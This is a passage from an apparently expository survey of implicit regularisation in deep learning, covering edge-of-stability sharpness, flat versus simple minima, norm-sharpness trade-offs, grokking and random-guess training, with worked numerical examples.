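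*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) defines Batch Sharpness as the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. It finds that Batch Sharpness, rather than ordinary sharpness, climbs to 2/η under SGD. It also proves, for quadratic losses, that SGD is unstable when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η, even if ordinary sharpness does not. Oscillation alone doesn't reliably show that training has reached this limit, because mini-batch training can oscillate for other reasons (*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2026).

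Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculate how far below 2/η the ordinary sharpness settles. As in the central flow, the bouncing must have a certain mean square to cancel progressive sharpening. At a sharpness of exactly 2/η the bounce neither grows nor shrinks by itself, so any added noise would make it grow. The sharpness has to settle lower, where each step shrinks the bounce just enough to offset the noise. The gap is

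ηbs²/(4a),

where a is the rate at which the loss gradient pushes the sharpness up, b is the squared length of the sharpness gradient (leaving out its part along the top eigenvector), and s² is the variance of the gradient noise along that eigenvector. In the valley from the previous section, a = 0.0001, b = 1 and η = 0.3. Noise with s = 0.02 would lower the sharpness from 6.67 to about 6.37. Doubling the batch size roughly halves s² and therefore the gap, which disappears with the full batch.

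Liao and colleagues also prove that SGD stays close to a predicted path for a limited number of steps if only one eigenvalue is near the limit and the noise is not too large. The formula for the gap also approximates the bounce and the sharpness as independent. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, the measured gaps agreed with the formula.

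## Does a flat minimum mean a simple function?

Label noise and large steps push training towards flat minima, where the loss curves little around the weights. This is a different property from the simplicity of the function that the weights compute.

### Making a network sharper without changing its function

Take one ReLU neuron with input weights b and output weight a, so that its output is a·relu(b·x). On the point x = (1, 2) with target 5, the weights b = (1, 2) and a = 1 fit exactly. With a single data point, the sharpness at an exact fit is the squared length of the output's gradient, here

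(b·x)² + a²‖x‖² = 25 + 5 = 30.

Multiplying b by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output the same for every input but raises the sharpness to about 2,500. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the sharpness limit 2/η is 200, so gradient descent could settle at the first setting but not at the second.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected to explaining generalisation by flatness. They proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp counterparts that compute the same function. In deeper networks, rescaling the weights can raise many Hessian eigenvalues at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region does not help, because rescaling extends that region without end, so every minimum has infinite volume. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized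 towards flat minima* (2024) gives a similar result for linear networks, where a solution can be arbitrarily sharp if one layer's weights are small enough.

The objection shows that sharp minima can generalise, but not that flat minima can fail to. Rescaling a plain ReLU network cannot make it arbitrarily flat, as Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* For the single neuron, the lowest sharpness is 2 × 5 × ‖x‖ = 22.4, reached when its two terms are equal, at b of about (0.67, 1.34) and a of about 1.5.

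### Comparing the flattest weights for each function

One reply to Dinh and his co-authors is therefore to score each function by the flattest weights that compute it. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian and calls this score the induced regulariser. Rescaling the weights cannot change the score, because it is already the minimum over all rescalings.

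Which functions flatness favors depends on the architecture. For the single neuron, every function that fits the point has the same lowest sharpness, 22.4, whether the product ab is (1, 2), (0, 2.5) or (5, 0), so flatness doesn't distinguish between them. In the diagonal network w = u² − v², however, (5, 0) is the flattest solution, as in the previous section.

Depth changes the answer again. If each coefficient of a diagonal network is a product of L weights, the lowest trace for a given w is proportional to the sum of xᵢ²|wᵢ|^(2 − 2/L). On the running example this gives:

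| Layers L | Flattest solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | (5, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 0.5) |
| 4 | (3.33, 0.83) |
| very many | (2.5, 1.25) |

So the flattest two-layer diagonal network is sparse, but the preference for sparsity disappears as layers are added. Ding and co-authors had earlier found the same exponent for diagonal networks with random measurements.

### Flat matrix products have a nearly minimal nuclear norm

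Fully connected linear networks do not lose their preference with depth. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* studies a matrix M that training writes as a product of L layers and observes through linear measurements. The main assumption is a restricted isometry property: for every rank-one matrix, the average squared measurement lies within a factor 1 ± δ of the sum of its squared entries. The lowest trace of the Hessian for M is then within the same factor of

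L(d₀d_L)^(1/L) ‖M‖_*^(2 − 2/L),

where d₀ and d_L are the dimensions of M and ‖M‖_* is its nuclear norm. This increases with the nuclear norm at every depth, so the flattest solution has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the minimum. With δ = 0.1 that is at most 22% above it.

The two-layer case shows where the nuclear norm comes from. If M = W₂W₁ and the measurements are random, the trace of the Hessian is roughly proportional to d₀‖W₂‖² + d_L‖W₁‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The product ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ is at least the nuclear norm of M. This sum is smallest when the product equals the nuclear norm and the two terms are equal, so the minimum trace is roughly proportional to the nuclear norm.

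A diagonal network is a matrix product whose off-diagonal entries stay at zero, but when the networks are deep, flatness relates to simplicity differently than it does in a fully connected network. In the fully connected network, the off-diagonal entries are also weights, and the loss curves as they move away from zero, so they add to the trace of the Hessian. The same function can therefore have a different flatness depending on which weights the network has.

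With random Gaussian measurements, the flattest solution recovers a rank-r matrix with dimensions d₀ and d_L from about r(d₀ + d_L) measurements, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The solution with the smallest sum of squared entries needs on the order of d₀d_L. With 2,500 measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix, the expected squared error of this second solution is still 75% of the error from predicting zero. These results describe the flattest solution, but not how training reaches it. They also don't cover matrix completion, where a rank-one matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved gives the same measurements as the zero matrix.

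### When all neurons compute the same feature

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze, and the clearest theorem needs strong assumptions. The previous section covered Gatmiry and colleagues' proof that label noise SGD reaches the flattest solution. They also show why that solution is simple. Their network sums m neurons with activation φ, each with an output weight of 1. When the inputs have length 1, the trace of the Hessian at an interpolating solution is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all neurons j and training points i.

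At the flattest solution, no movement along the set of interpolating solutions can lower the trace of the Hessian. The gradient of the trace must then be a linear combination of the gradients of the network's outputs at the training points. If the inputs are linearly independent, this requires that, for each training point xᵢ, φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) has the same value for every neuron j. If φ″ is also strictly increasing, every neuron must have the same response to xᵢ. The matrix of responses, with one row for each neuron and one column for each training point, therefore has identical rows and rank one.

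For example, two neurons with the activation φ(z) = z³ fit the point (1, 2) with target 5 when their responses satisfy z₁³ + z₂³ = 5. The trace is proportional to z₁⁴ + z₂⁴, which is 8.6 if only one neuron responds and 6.8 if both respond equally, with z = 1.36. The flatter solution uses both neurons, so the network is not simple in the sense of using few units. But a single neuron with a larger output weight could compute the same function.

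The theorem requires at least as many input dimensions as training points, and an activation that either has positive first and third derivatives or is the cube, which excludes ReLU. It holds for any labels, so the flattest solution has this simple form even when the labels are random. Neurons that agree on the training points can still differ on other inputs, because label noise SGD never changes the part of a neuron's weights that lies outside the span of the data. The neurons become identical only if they start without such a part.

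Gatmiry and colleagues also tried cases outside the theorem. With six points in five dimensions, a rank-one solution was no longer possible, and all but two of the singular values of the response matrix went to zero. With 15 points in ten dimensions, the rank stayed high but the neurons gathered into a few clusters.

### Stable ReLU networks are smooth where the data lie

For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, flatness limits how sharply the function can bend. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, count a function as stable if at least one setting of the weights that computes it is stable, which deals with the rescaling objection. They prove that the sharpness of an interpolating solution is at least

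1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx,

where f is the network's function and g is a weighting set by the training inputs. Since SGD can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, every stable solution satisfies

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

A ReLU network's function consists of straight pieces, so the integral adds up the changes of slope at its kinks, each multiplied by g. If the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, then g is 0.68 at x = 0 and 0.07 at x = 1.5. With η = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1.5, so a single kink can change the slope by at most 2.2 at x = 0 but by up to 21 at x = 1.5. Beyond the outermost training inputs g is zero, so flatness does not limit the function there.

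This bound does not depend on the starting weights, unlike most results for small steps. In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the learning rate. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother interpolating function. This version of the bound assumes that no kink falls on a training point; a second version drops that assumption but has an extra term. The bound only excludes functions that bend too much, and doesn't imply that SGD finds the smoothest of the rest.

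### Flat networks that memorise

Adding one component to the architecture can break the link between flatness and generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) compares small variants of a two-layer ReLU network on one task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The paper measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

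They proved that, without bias terms, every flattest solution generalises once the number of examples is of order d log d, whereas a kernel method with the network's initial features needs on the order of d². With bias terms, some flattest solutions output zero on every input outside the training set. By the single-neuron calculation above, fitting an example (x, y) requires a squared gradient length of at least 2|y|‖x‖, and a network can reach this minimum for every example at once in more than one way. It can share four neurons among all the examples, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, or it can give each example its own neuron, with a bias that switches the neuron off everywhere else. Both solutions are as flat as possible, but only the first generalises. Without a bias, this kind of memorisation is impossible because every neuron responds to about half of all possible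 inputs.

They then trained the networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that Foret and co-authors introduced in 2021. At each step, SAM moves a short distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. With one example per batch, and small steps and a small ρ, it favours a low trace of the Hessian, like label noise SGD. The runs used d = 30 and 100 training examples:

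| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Result with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| no bias | yes | perfect generalisation |
| simplified batch normalisation | yes, under a condition on the training set | good generalisation |
| bias | no | much worse than gradient descent with weight decay |
| simplified layer normalisation | no | almost perfect generalisation |

Seeking flatness did harm in the network with a bias. SAM found a flatter minimum there than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's test accuracy started to fall after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, memorising solutions of minimal sharpness also exist, but SAM avoided them. The table therefore rules out the claims that the flattest solutions always generalise and that flatness-seeking algorithms work only where all the flattest solutions generalise.

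### Can stability explain the choice among equally flat solutions?

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, propose that coherence distinguishes equally flat solutions. Coherence measures how much the curvature from different training examples overlaps. For the squared loss with one output, the overlap between two examples at an interpolating solution is the absolute inner product of their output gradients. These overlaps form an n × n matrix S, and the coherence σ is the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the largest curvature of any single example's loss. In a memorising network, where each example has its own neuron, the gradients are perpendicular and σ takes its lowest value, 1.

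On the same product task, they construct solutions that look at C inputs instead of only the two that matter, with one neuron for each of the 2^C sign patterns. All of these have the same trace, but each extra input roughly halves the coherence. Near a minimum with sharpness λ₁, SGD with batch size B diverges if

η ≥ σ / (λ₁ √(n/B − 1)).

Chang and Khanna conclude that simpler solutions, which have higher σ, are more stable, and that SAM strengthens the preference for them by tightening the stability condition.

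This conclusion holds only if λ₁ stays fixed while σ changes, and in their construction it doesn't. The gradients there never point against one another, so λ₁ is exactly the largest eigenvalue of S divided by n. It rises in proportion to σ, so σ/λ₁ is the same for the simple, complicated and memorising solutions, and the condition does not rank them.

Their experiments are mixed as well. When training started close to one of the constructed solutions, it converged faster for small C. In full training runs, SAM with ρ = 0.1 gave a lower trace than SGD (29 against 52) and a lower effective rank of the features (5.6 against 6.2). But its coherence was about half that of SGD (66 against 134), although their theory predicts that SAM favours coherent solutions. Their network also has bias terms, and Wen and colleagues found that SAM generalised badly in that variant. So coherence is a plausible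 way to distinguish solutions that flatness cannot, but the case that it determines which one training finds is weak.

### The logistic loss is flat wherever the network is confident

A more basic problem in classification is that the weights keep growing on separable data, which sends the sharpness to zero for any classifier that gets all the training points right, including one with a poor margin. This happens because the curvature of the logistic loss contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a label, and this factor goes to zero as the model becomes certain. For example, the sharpness of a linear classifier on the point (1, 2) with label +1 is 5p(1 − p), which is 0.98 when w·x = 1 and 0.0002 when w·x = 10, whatever the direction of w.

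Qiao and Wang use this to construct a counterexample for ReLU networks with one input. For n equally spaced points with arbitrary labels, they build a network that outputs +γ or −γ at each point to match its label, and whose sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). Raising γ makes the network arbitrarily flat, even though it has memorised every label, including noise. This can't happen with the squared loss, because a function that fits noisy targets has to bend often, and the bound of Mulayoff and colleagues implies that such functions are sharp.

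Flatness still constrains the function where the network is uncertain. Qiao and Wang prove a similar limit on bending between the leftmost and rightmost regions in which the outputs are small. Inside that range, the excess error of a flat solution shrinks like n^(−2/5), the best possible rate for functions of limited total bending. They have to assume that the solution already generalises to some extent, and that it fits the training data in the range at least as well as the true function does. In their experiments, with 80 to 400 noisy examples and 400 neurons, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not reach the memorising solutions, so something other than flatness must have kept it away from them. Larger learning rates gave smoother functions.

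### Does sharpness predict test error?

Early experiments suggested that a flat minimum does mean a simple function. Keskar and co-authors found in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error. In a large comparison, Jiang and co-authors found that measures based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation. Both studies mostly used small image datasets and networks without attention.

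Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, repeated the test on larger models. To address the rescaling objection, they used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes by an amount proportional to its size. They computed it with and without normalising the network's outputs, since the cross-entropy loss flattens as outputs grow. They summarised the results with a rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper models always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower test error.

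| Models | What they found |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error 21.8% to 37.2% | no useful relation with normalised outputs; negative correlation without |
| 72 CLIP image models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful relation on ImageNet; negative correlation on three altered versions of it |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned with different random seeds | correlation never above 0.04 |
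| ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without normalised outputs |

The CIFAR-10 rows include only models with at most 1% training error, so being far from a minimum cannot explain the result. For the ResNets, sharpness tracked test error closely among models trained with the same data augmentation, but not across models trained with different augmentation. For the BERT models, test error on one set of altered sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness did not predict which models had lower error.

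Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate. A larger learning rate gives flatter solutions and often helps a network that starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, a larger learning rate can destroy features learned from a much larger dataset, and the flatter model then does worse on unfamiliar images.

They also show that which functions count as flat depends on how flatness is measured, even after the rescaling problem is fixed. In a diagonal network with uncorrelated inputs of equal size, and with suitably scaled perturbations, the average rise in the loss measures the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, and the worst-case rise measures the size of the largest coefficient. The first is a good guide if the true function is sparse and the second if it is spread out, so choosing a measure means making an assumption about the data. Even across 200 sparse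 diagonal networks, where the right measure is known, its correlation with test error was only about 0.8.

The single neuron shows the same ambiguity. For every function that fits the data, the flattest weights have sharpness 22.4, but the average version of adaptive sharpness is proportional to 25 + w₁² + 4w₂², where w = ab. This expression equals 42 at w = (1, 2) and 50 at (5, 0), and its lowest value among the functions that fit is 37.5, at (2.5, 1.25). Rescaling changes neither score, but only adaptive sharpness distinguishes between these functions.

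Newer measures have not ended the dispute. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) found no significant correlation for relative flatness, another measure unaffected by rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian and reports a strong correlation with generalisation. It also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they predict generalisation.

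The answer also depends on how the models came to differ. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST and compared their flatness on the loss of the smallest training set, which all of them fit. To measure flatness, they moved away from each solution in 500 random directions until the loss passed 0.1 and estimated the volume enclosed. The network trained on 1% of the data had by far the largest volume and the worst test accuracy, and the same happened on CIFAR-10. But when they varied only the batch size, a larger volume went with higher accuracy, as in the early experiments.

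## Do the biases pull against each other?

In the running example, the solution with the smallest norm and the flattest solution lie at opposite ends of the line. The calculation is simplest if the diagonal network loses its v weights, so that each coefficient is a single square, w = θ², and cannot be negative. The sharpness at an exact fit then equals the lower bound from the section on large learning rates:

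4θ₁² + 16θ₂² = 4(w₁ + 4w₂).

Every solution satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the sharpness equals 20 + 8w₂, while the ℓ1 norm, w₁ + w₂, equals 5 − w₂. Moving from (5, 0) to (0, 2.5) halves the norm to 2.5 but doubles the sharpness to 40. The ℓ1 norm of w is also the squared Euclidean norm of θ, so in this model a preference for small weights is the same as a preference for sparse coefficients.

The two preferences differ because the norm and the sharpness depend on input size in opposite ways. Producing one unit of output from an input of size x takes a coefficient of 1/x, which adds 1/x to the norm and 4x to the sharpness. Preferring a small norm therefore means using the largest input, while preferring flatness means using the smallest.

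Part of this conflict exists in every homogeneous network trained on half the mean squared error. If the network is homogeneous of order L, then at an exact fit, moving the weights θ along their own direction changes output i at the rate Lyᵢ/‖θ‖. The loss therefore curves in that direction by L² times the mean squared target, divided by ‖θ‖². The sharpness is at least as large as the curvature in any one direction, so

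sharpness × ‖θ‖² ≥ L² × (mean of yᵢ²).

In the example the right side is 4 × 25 = 100. Both (0, 2.5) and (5, 0) meet the bound exactly, since 40 × 2.5 = 20 × 5 = 100. No solution can have both the lower norm and the lower sharpness.

In larger networks the bound is usually loose. For a three-layer ReLU network with targets of size 1 and a sharpness of 20, it requires a squared norm of at least 0.45, far below that of ordinary random starting weights. So the bound guarantees a conflict only when the weights are close to the smallest that can fit the data.

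### Inputs of equal scale

With more training points, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit in the θ² network is

4(m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …),

where mᵢ is the mean square of input i. This is the weighted ℓ1 norm that label noise SGD lowers. If all the inputs have the same mean square, the flattest solution is therefore also the one with the smallest norm.

Engineers often rescale inputs to equal size before training, which removes this source of conflict. Halving the second input in the example turns the data point into (1, 1). Every solution with non-negative coefficients then has ℓ1 norm 5 and sharpness 20, so neither bias favors one of these solutions over another.

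The agreement depends on measuring flatness by the trace, though. Take a θ² network with three inputs and two training points, (3, 5, 0) with target 3 and (4, 0, 5) with target 4. Each input has a mean square of 12.5. Two of the solutions compare as follows:

| Solution w | ℓ1 norm | Trace of the Hessian | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 70 | 40 |

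The sparse solution (first row) has the lower trace but the higher sharpness, because all its curvature is in one direction. Label noise would favour this solution. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.045 has a sharpness limit of 44, so it cannot settle there but can settle at the solution in the second row.

This may help explain why, as mentioned earlier, large steps have helped SGD find sparse solutions but hindered gradient descent. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* also cites experiments on feature learning in which large steps without randomness were not enough to make the features sparse.

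### The learning rate chooses between norm and sharpness

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* measured the trade-off in neural networks. Its main experiments used fully connected networks with three layers of weights and 200 units per hidden layer, trained on 5,000 examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate and compared the norm and sharpness of the weights at the end of training. Further experiments repeated the comparison with other architectures.

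The results changed at a critical learning rate of 2/s, where s is the largest sharpness along the gradient flow path from the same starting weights. Below this rate, gradient descent never reaches the edge of stability and stays close to gradient flow, so the final norm and sharpness hardly depend on the learning rate. Above it, a larger learning rate generally gave a lower sharpness and a larger norm.

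The critical rate depends on the greatest sharpness along the whole path. In the example, gradient flow from tiny weights is sharpest at the end, where the sharpness is 40, so the critical rate is 0.05. If θ starts at (0.1, 2), the sharpness falls from 76 to about 40, so the critical rate is 0.026.

In several settings, test error was a U-shaped function of the learning rate, with its minimum at an intermediate value above the critical learning rate, but not in others. The running example shows how both results can arise. The table gives the end point of the central flow started from tiny weights at four learning rates, and the test error for three possible true functions. The test error is the mean squared error on new inputs whose two entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

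| Learning rate | End point | ℓ1 norm | Sharpness | Test error if the truth is (0, 2.5) | … if it is (2, 1.5) | … if it is (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 5.0 | 31.3 |
| 0.06 | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.3 | 33.3 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.08 | (3.75, 0.63) | 4.4 | 25 | 17.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| just under 0.1 | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 20 | 31.3 | 11.3 | 0 |

All three true functions fit the training point, so the training data can't determine which column applies. The error is U-shaped in the learning rate only when the true function uses both inputs. If it uses only the larger input, small learning rates are best. If it uses only the smaller one, the best rate is the largest at which training can still converge.

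The paper also proves a version of the U shape. For diagonal linear networks, it shows that the smallest-norm and lowest-sharpness solutions generally differ, and that on a simple regression task neither has the lowest expected test error. This is plausible from the table, where both extremes rely on a single input and so do badly when the true function needs two. However, the theorem does not guarantee that any learning rate reaches the best solution. In the example, an intermediate rate reaches it because the solutions form a single line segment, which the sharpness limit crosses at one point.

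The researchers conclude that good generalisation may come from a balance between the two preferences. MCML's *The Learning Rate Does More Than Set the Pace* (2026), a plain-language account from the research centre where several of them work, describes the learning rate as a kind of regulariser. The researchers' experiments support the claim that the learning rate moves norm and sharpness in opposite directions. The experiments are weaker evidence about what causes the change in test error, because changing the learning rate changes both quantities, along with anything else that depends on the training path.

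The trade-off may also be absent when the starting weights are very large. If every entry of u and v in the full diagonal network starts at 10, the sharpness is about 4,000 and the squared norm is 400, so their product is far above the bound of 100. Oscillating at the edge of stability pushes towards lower sharpness, which here means shrinking all the weights, so the norm and the sharpness fall together.

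### Early and late preferences

Two biases can also conflict because they act at different times. A network with large starting weights first fits the data in the lazy regime, which favours the solution closest to its starting weights. If training continues, a bias toward small norm or large margin can slowly move the network to a different solution. Researchers have proposed this as a cause of grokking, the sharp improvement on new data that can come long after a network has fitted its training data.

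Power and co-authors named this phenomenon "grokking" in 2022 after training small transformers on arithmetic tables. When they trained a network on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97, it was nearly perfect on those equations within 1,000 steps but took almost a million steps to reach the same accuracy on the other half.

The diagonal network w = u² − v² shows the same kind of delay in a form that can be solved. Suppose that u and v start at α = 10 and that training includes a weak weight decay, which is an explicit penalty of (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) with λ = 0.001. Weight decay multiplies every weight by e^(−λt) on top of the usual dynamics, so the earlier formula still holds with a shrinking scale:

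w_i = 2α(t)² sinh(c x_i), with α(t) = 10e^(−λt).

The number c adjusts to keep the training point almost exactly fitted. The network therefore passes through the solutions that gradient flow would reach from smaller and smaller starting weights:

| Time | Scale α(t) | w | Prediction at the new input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 4.00 |
| 2,300 | 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 3.89 |
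| 3,450 | 0.32 | (0.46, 2.27) | 3.18 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.73 |
| 6,900 | 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.52 |

The training error falls below 0.002 by time 0.002. If the true function is (0, 2.5), the right prediction at (2, 1) is 2.5, and the network's prediction stays far from that for a million times as long as it took to fit the data. Most of the improvement comes between times 2,300 and 4,600.

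Lyu, Jin and four co-authors proved in 2023 that this happens more generally. For homogeneous networks with a large starting scale α and a small weight decay λ, training stays near the lazy solution until a time of about (log α)/λ. Soon afterwards it moves to a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm (in regression) or the largest margin (in classification). In the example, this time is (log 10)/0.001, or about 2,300, when the scale reaches 1 and the prediction starts to change noticeably.

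The late solution isn't always better. If the true function were (1, 2), the lazy solution would be right from the start and continued training would spoil it. Lyu and his co-authors also produced this reverse case, which they called misgrokking. The account explains why a network's solution can change late in training, but whether the change helps depends on the data.

Weight decay causes much of this move, and it is an explicit regulariser. A logistic-type loss can cause the same move without it, because the weights keep growing until the starting weights no longer matter, but this can take far longer. Suppose the diagonal network classifies the single point (1, 2) with the exponential loss. The coefficients start to leave the lazy direction clearly when c reaches about 1. With α = 1, the loss is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the direction of w has moved from (1, 2) to about (1, 3.1). With α = 10,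 the loss would have to fall to about e^(−1,686), which no ordinary training run reaches, so a large start without weight decay would leave this network in its lazy phase.

Kumar and co-authors, also in 2023, found grokking without weight decay in a two-layer network trained on polynomial regression with plain gradient descent. They attributed it to a late move from lazy to rich training. This result fits the general idea of an early and a late phase, but it shows that an explicit penalty that shrinks the weights cannot be the only cause of grokking.

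### Estimating which penalty is at work

When several preferences act on one training run, it would be useful to measure the strength of each. The first section described how Rudoler and colleagues do this for one penalty, by treating the final weights as if they minimised the loss plus that penalty. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel. With several candidate penalties R₁, R₂ and so on, the condition becomes

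−∇L = λ₁∇R₁ + λ₂∇R₂ + …

This gives one equation for each weight in the network. Ordinary linear regression then finds the strengths λ, treating each weight as a data point.

In the first section's example, stopping after one step at (0.5, 1) matched the ℓ2 penalty ½‖w‖² with strength 5. If we add the ℓ1 norm as a second candidate, the regression gives it a strength of 0 and leaves the ℓ2 strength at 5, because the ℓ1 gradient there, (1, 1), points in a different direction from the ℓ2 gradient.

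At w = (1, 1) the two gradients would be the same, so any split of the total strength between the penalties would fit equally well. When the gradients are nearly parallel, small errors can change the estimated split substantially. At (1, 1.1), if −∇L is (2, 2.1), the regression returns a strength of 1 for each penalty. If a small error changes −∇L to (2, 2.15), it returns 1.5 for the ℓ2 penalty and 0.5 for the ℓ1 norm, although the sum is still 2.

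The problem applies to norm and flatness. In the θ² network, the gradient of the squared norm is 2θᵢ in each weight, and the gradient of the trace of the Hessian is 8mᵢθᵢ, where mᵢ is the mean square of input i. If all inputs have the same mean square, the two gradients are parallel, and this kind of measurement cannot distinguish a preference for small weights from a preference for flat minima. In the running example at w = (1, 2), the gradients are about 25 degrees apart, so the method could separate the two preferences.

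More equations reduce the error. Rudoler and colleagues show that the error scales like √(r/p), where r is the number of candidate penalties and p is the effective number of weights, which falls when the equations overlap. They suggest getting more equations by retraining the model on new datasets, or on resampled versions of the original, since each run ends at different weights.

They first tested the method on deep ReLU networks trained with known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, using 36 combinations of strengths and ten datasets for each combination. The estimates were accurate for intermediate strengths. Weak penalties left too little signal to measure, and strong ones pushed many weights so close to zero that the smoothed ℓ1 penalty became indistinguishable from the ℓ2 penalty.

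The next test was early stopping in linear regression, where theory gives the exact penalty. The penalty is quadratic, acts on each direction of the data separately, and weakens as training goes on. In the running example with η = 0.1, its strength along (1, 2) after t steps is 5/(2^t − 1), which is 5 after one step, 1.67 after two and 0.005 after ten.

Rudoler and colleagues used 1,000 examples with ten inputs, so the penalty was a symmetric matrix with 55 separate entries. One training run supplied only ten equations, but combining ten runs on different datasets recovered the matrix. They also fitted a simpler, diagonal penalty to a single run. Training to convergence with this penalty gave the same weights as stopping early, even though it differed from the matrix in the theory. A fitted penalty can therefore reproduce a solution without being the one derived from theory, because many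 different penalties can lead to the same minimum.

This version of the method cannot detect these biases at an interpolating solution, because the loss gradient there is zero and the regression returns zero strength for every candidate penalty. It would give the same result at (0, 2.5) as at (5, 0), although the first has the smallest norm and the second the lowest sharpness. The method can detect a preference only where that preference keeps the network from fitting the data completely.

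A second version avoids this by comparing each update along the path with the one an unregularised reference would make, then fitting penalties to the difference. Rudoler and colleagues took gradient flow as the reference and looked for the penalty on large gradients that finite steps add. They could then compare the strengths they estimated with the value that theory predicts, η/4 times the squared length of the gradient. They also reproduced earlier findings that strengthening this penalty is associated with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy.

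No exact answer is known for dropout in deep networks. In one study, researchers trained MNIST classifiers of several widths and depths at various dropout rates, with ten random seeds each, and fitted a single ℓ2 penalty at the end of training. At high dropout rates, the fitted strength rose clearly in narrow networks, as one might expect, but in wide networks it was generally smaller and stayed flat or fell. The ℓ2 penalty accounted for only a small share of the loss gradient, and networks retrained from the same starting weights with the fitted penalty in place of dropout did not match the originals' test performance. Dropout acts partly like an ℓ2 penalty in these networks, but most of its effect is different.

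## Does the preference come from SGD or from the network itself?

The volume hypothesis, the claim that good solutions fill most of the low-loss region, does not depend on any particular training procedure. If it is right, small norms and simple features could come from the architecture, as properties of its typical solutions. SGD's solutions would have them because they are typical too.

An architecture can make some solutions more likely than others without any training. For example, we can fit a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ to the data point (1, 2) with target 5 by drawing random weights until the output is very close to 5. If we draw w₁ and w₂ uniformly between −9 and 9, all the solutions in that range are equally likely. In about 1% of the successful draws, w₁ is within 0.1 of zero, which puts w close to the sparse solution (0, 2.5). If each weight is instead a product uv, with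 u and v drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, this happens in about 5% of the successful draws, because many pairs of numbers have a small product. Gradient flow from tiny weights on this product model, called a diagonal network, ends near (0, 2.5) every time. So the architecture makes the sparse solution more likely here, but the optimiser accounts for most of the preference for it.

### Training by guessing

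In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and co-authors trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model. The researchers inferred that the shape of the loss matters more for generalisation than the choice of optimiser.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. This network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks they found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

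The training sets were tiny because guessing takes so many tries. Random answers match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that make small changes to the best weights found so far. The solutions found this way also generalised about as well as SGD's, but as they acknowledged, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because the searches do not sample solutions at random.

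The main result also depends on how one compares the networks. Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size, computed the loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. Without this grouping, SGD did much better than guessing, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

### A better start for SGD

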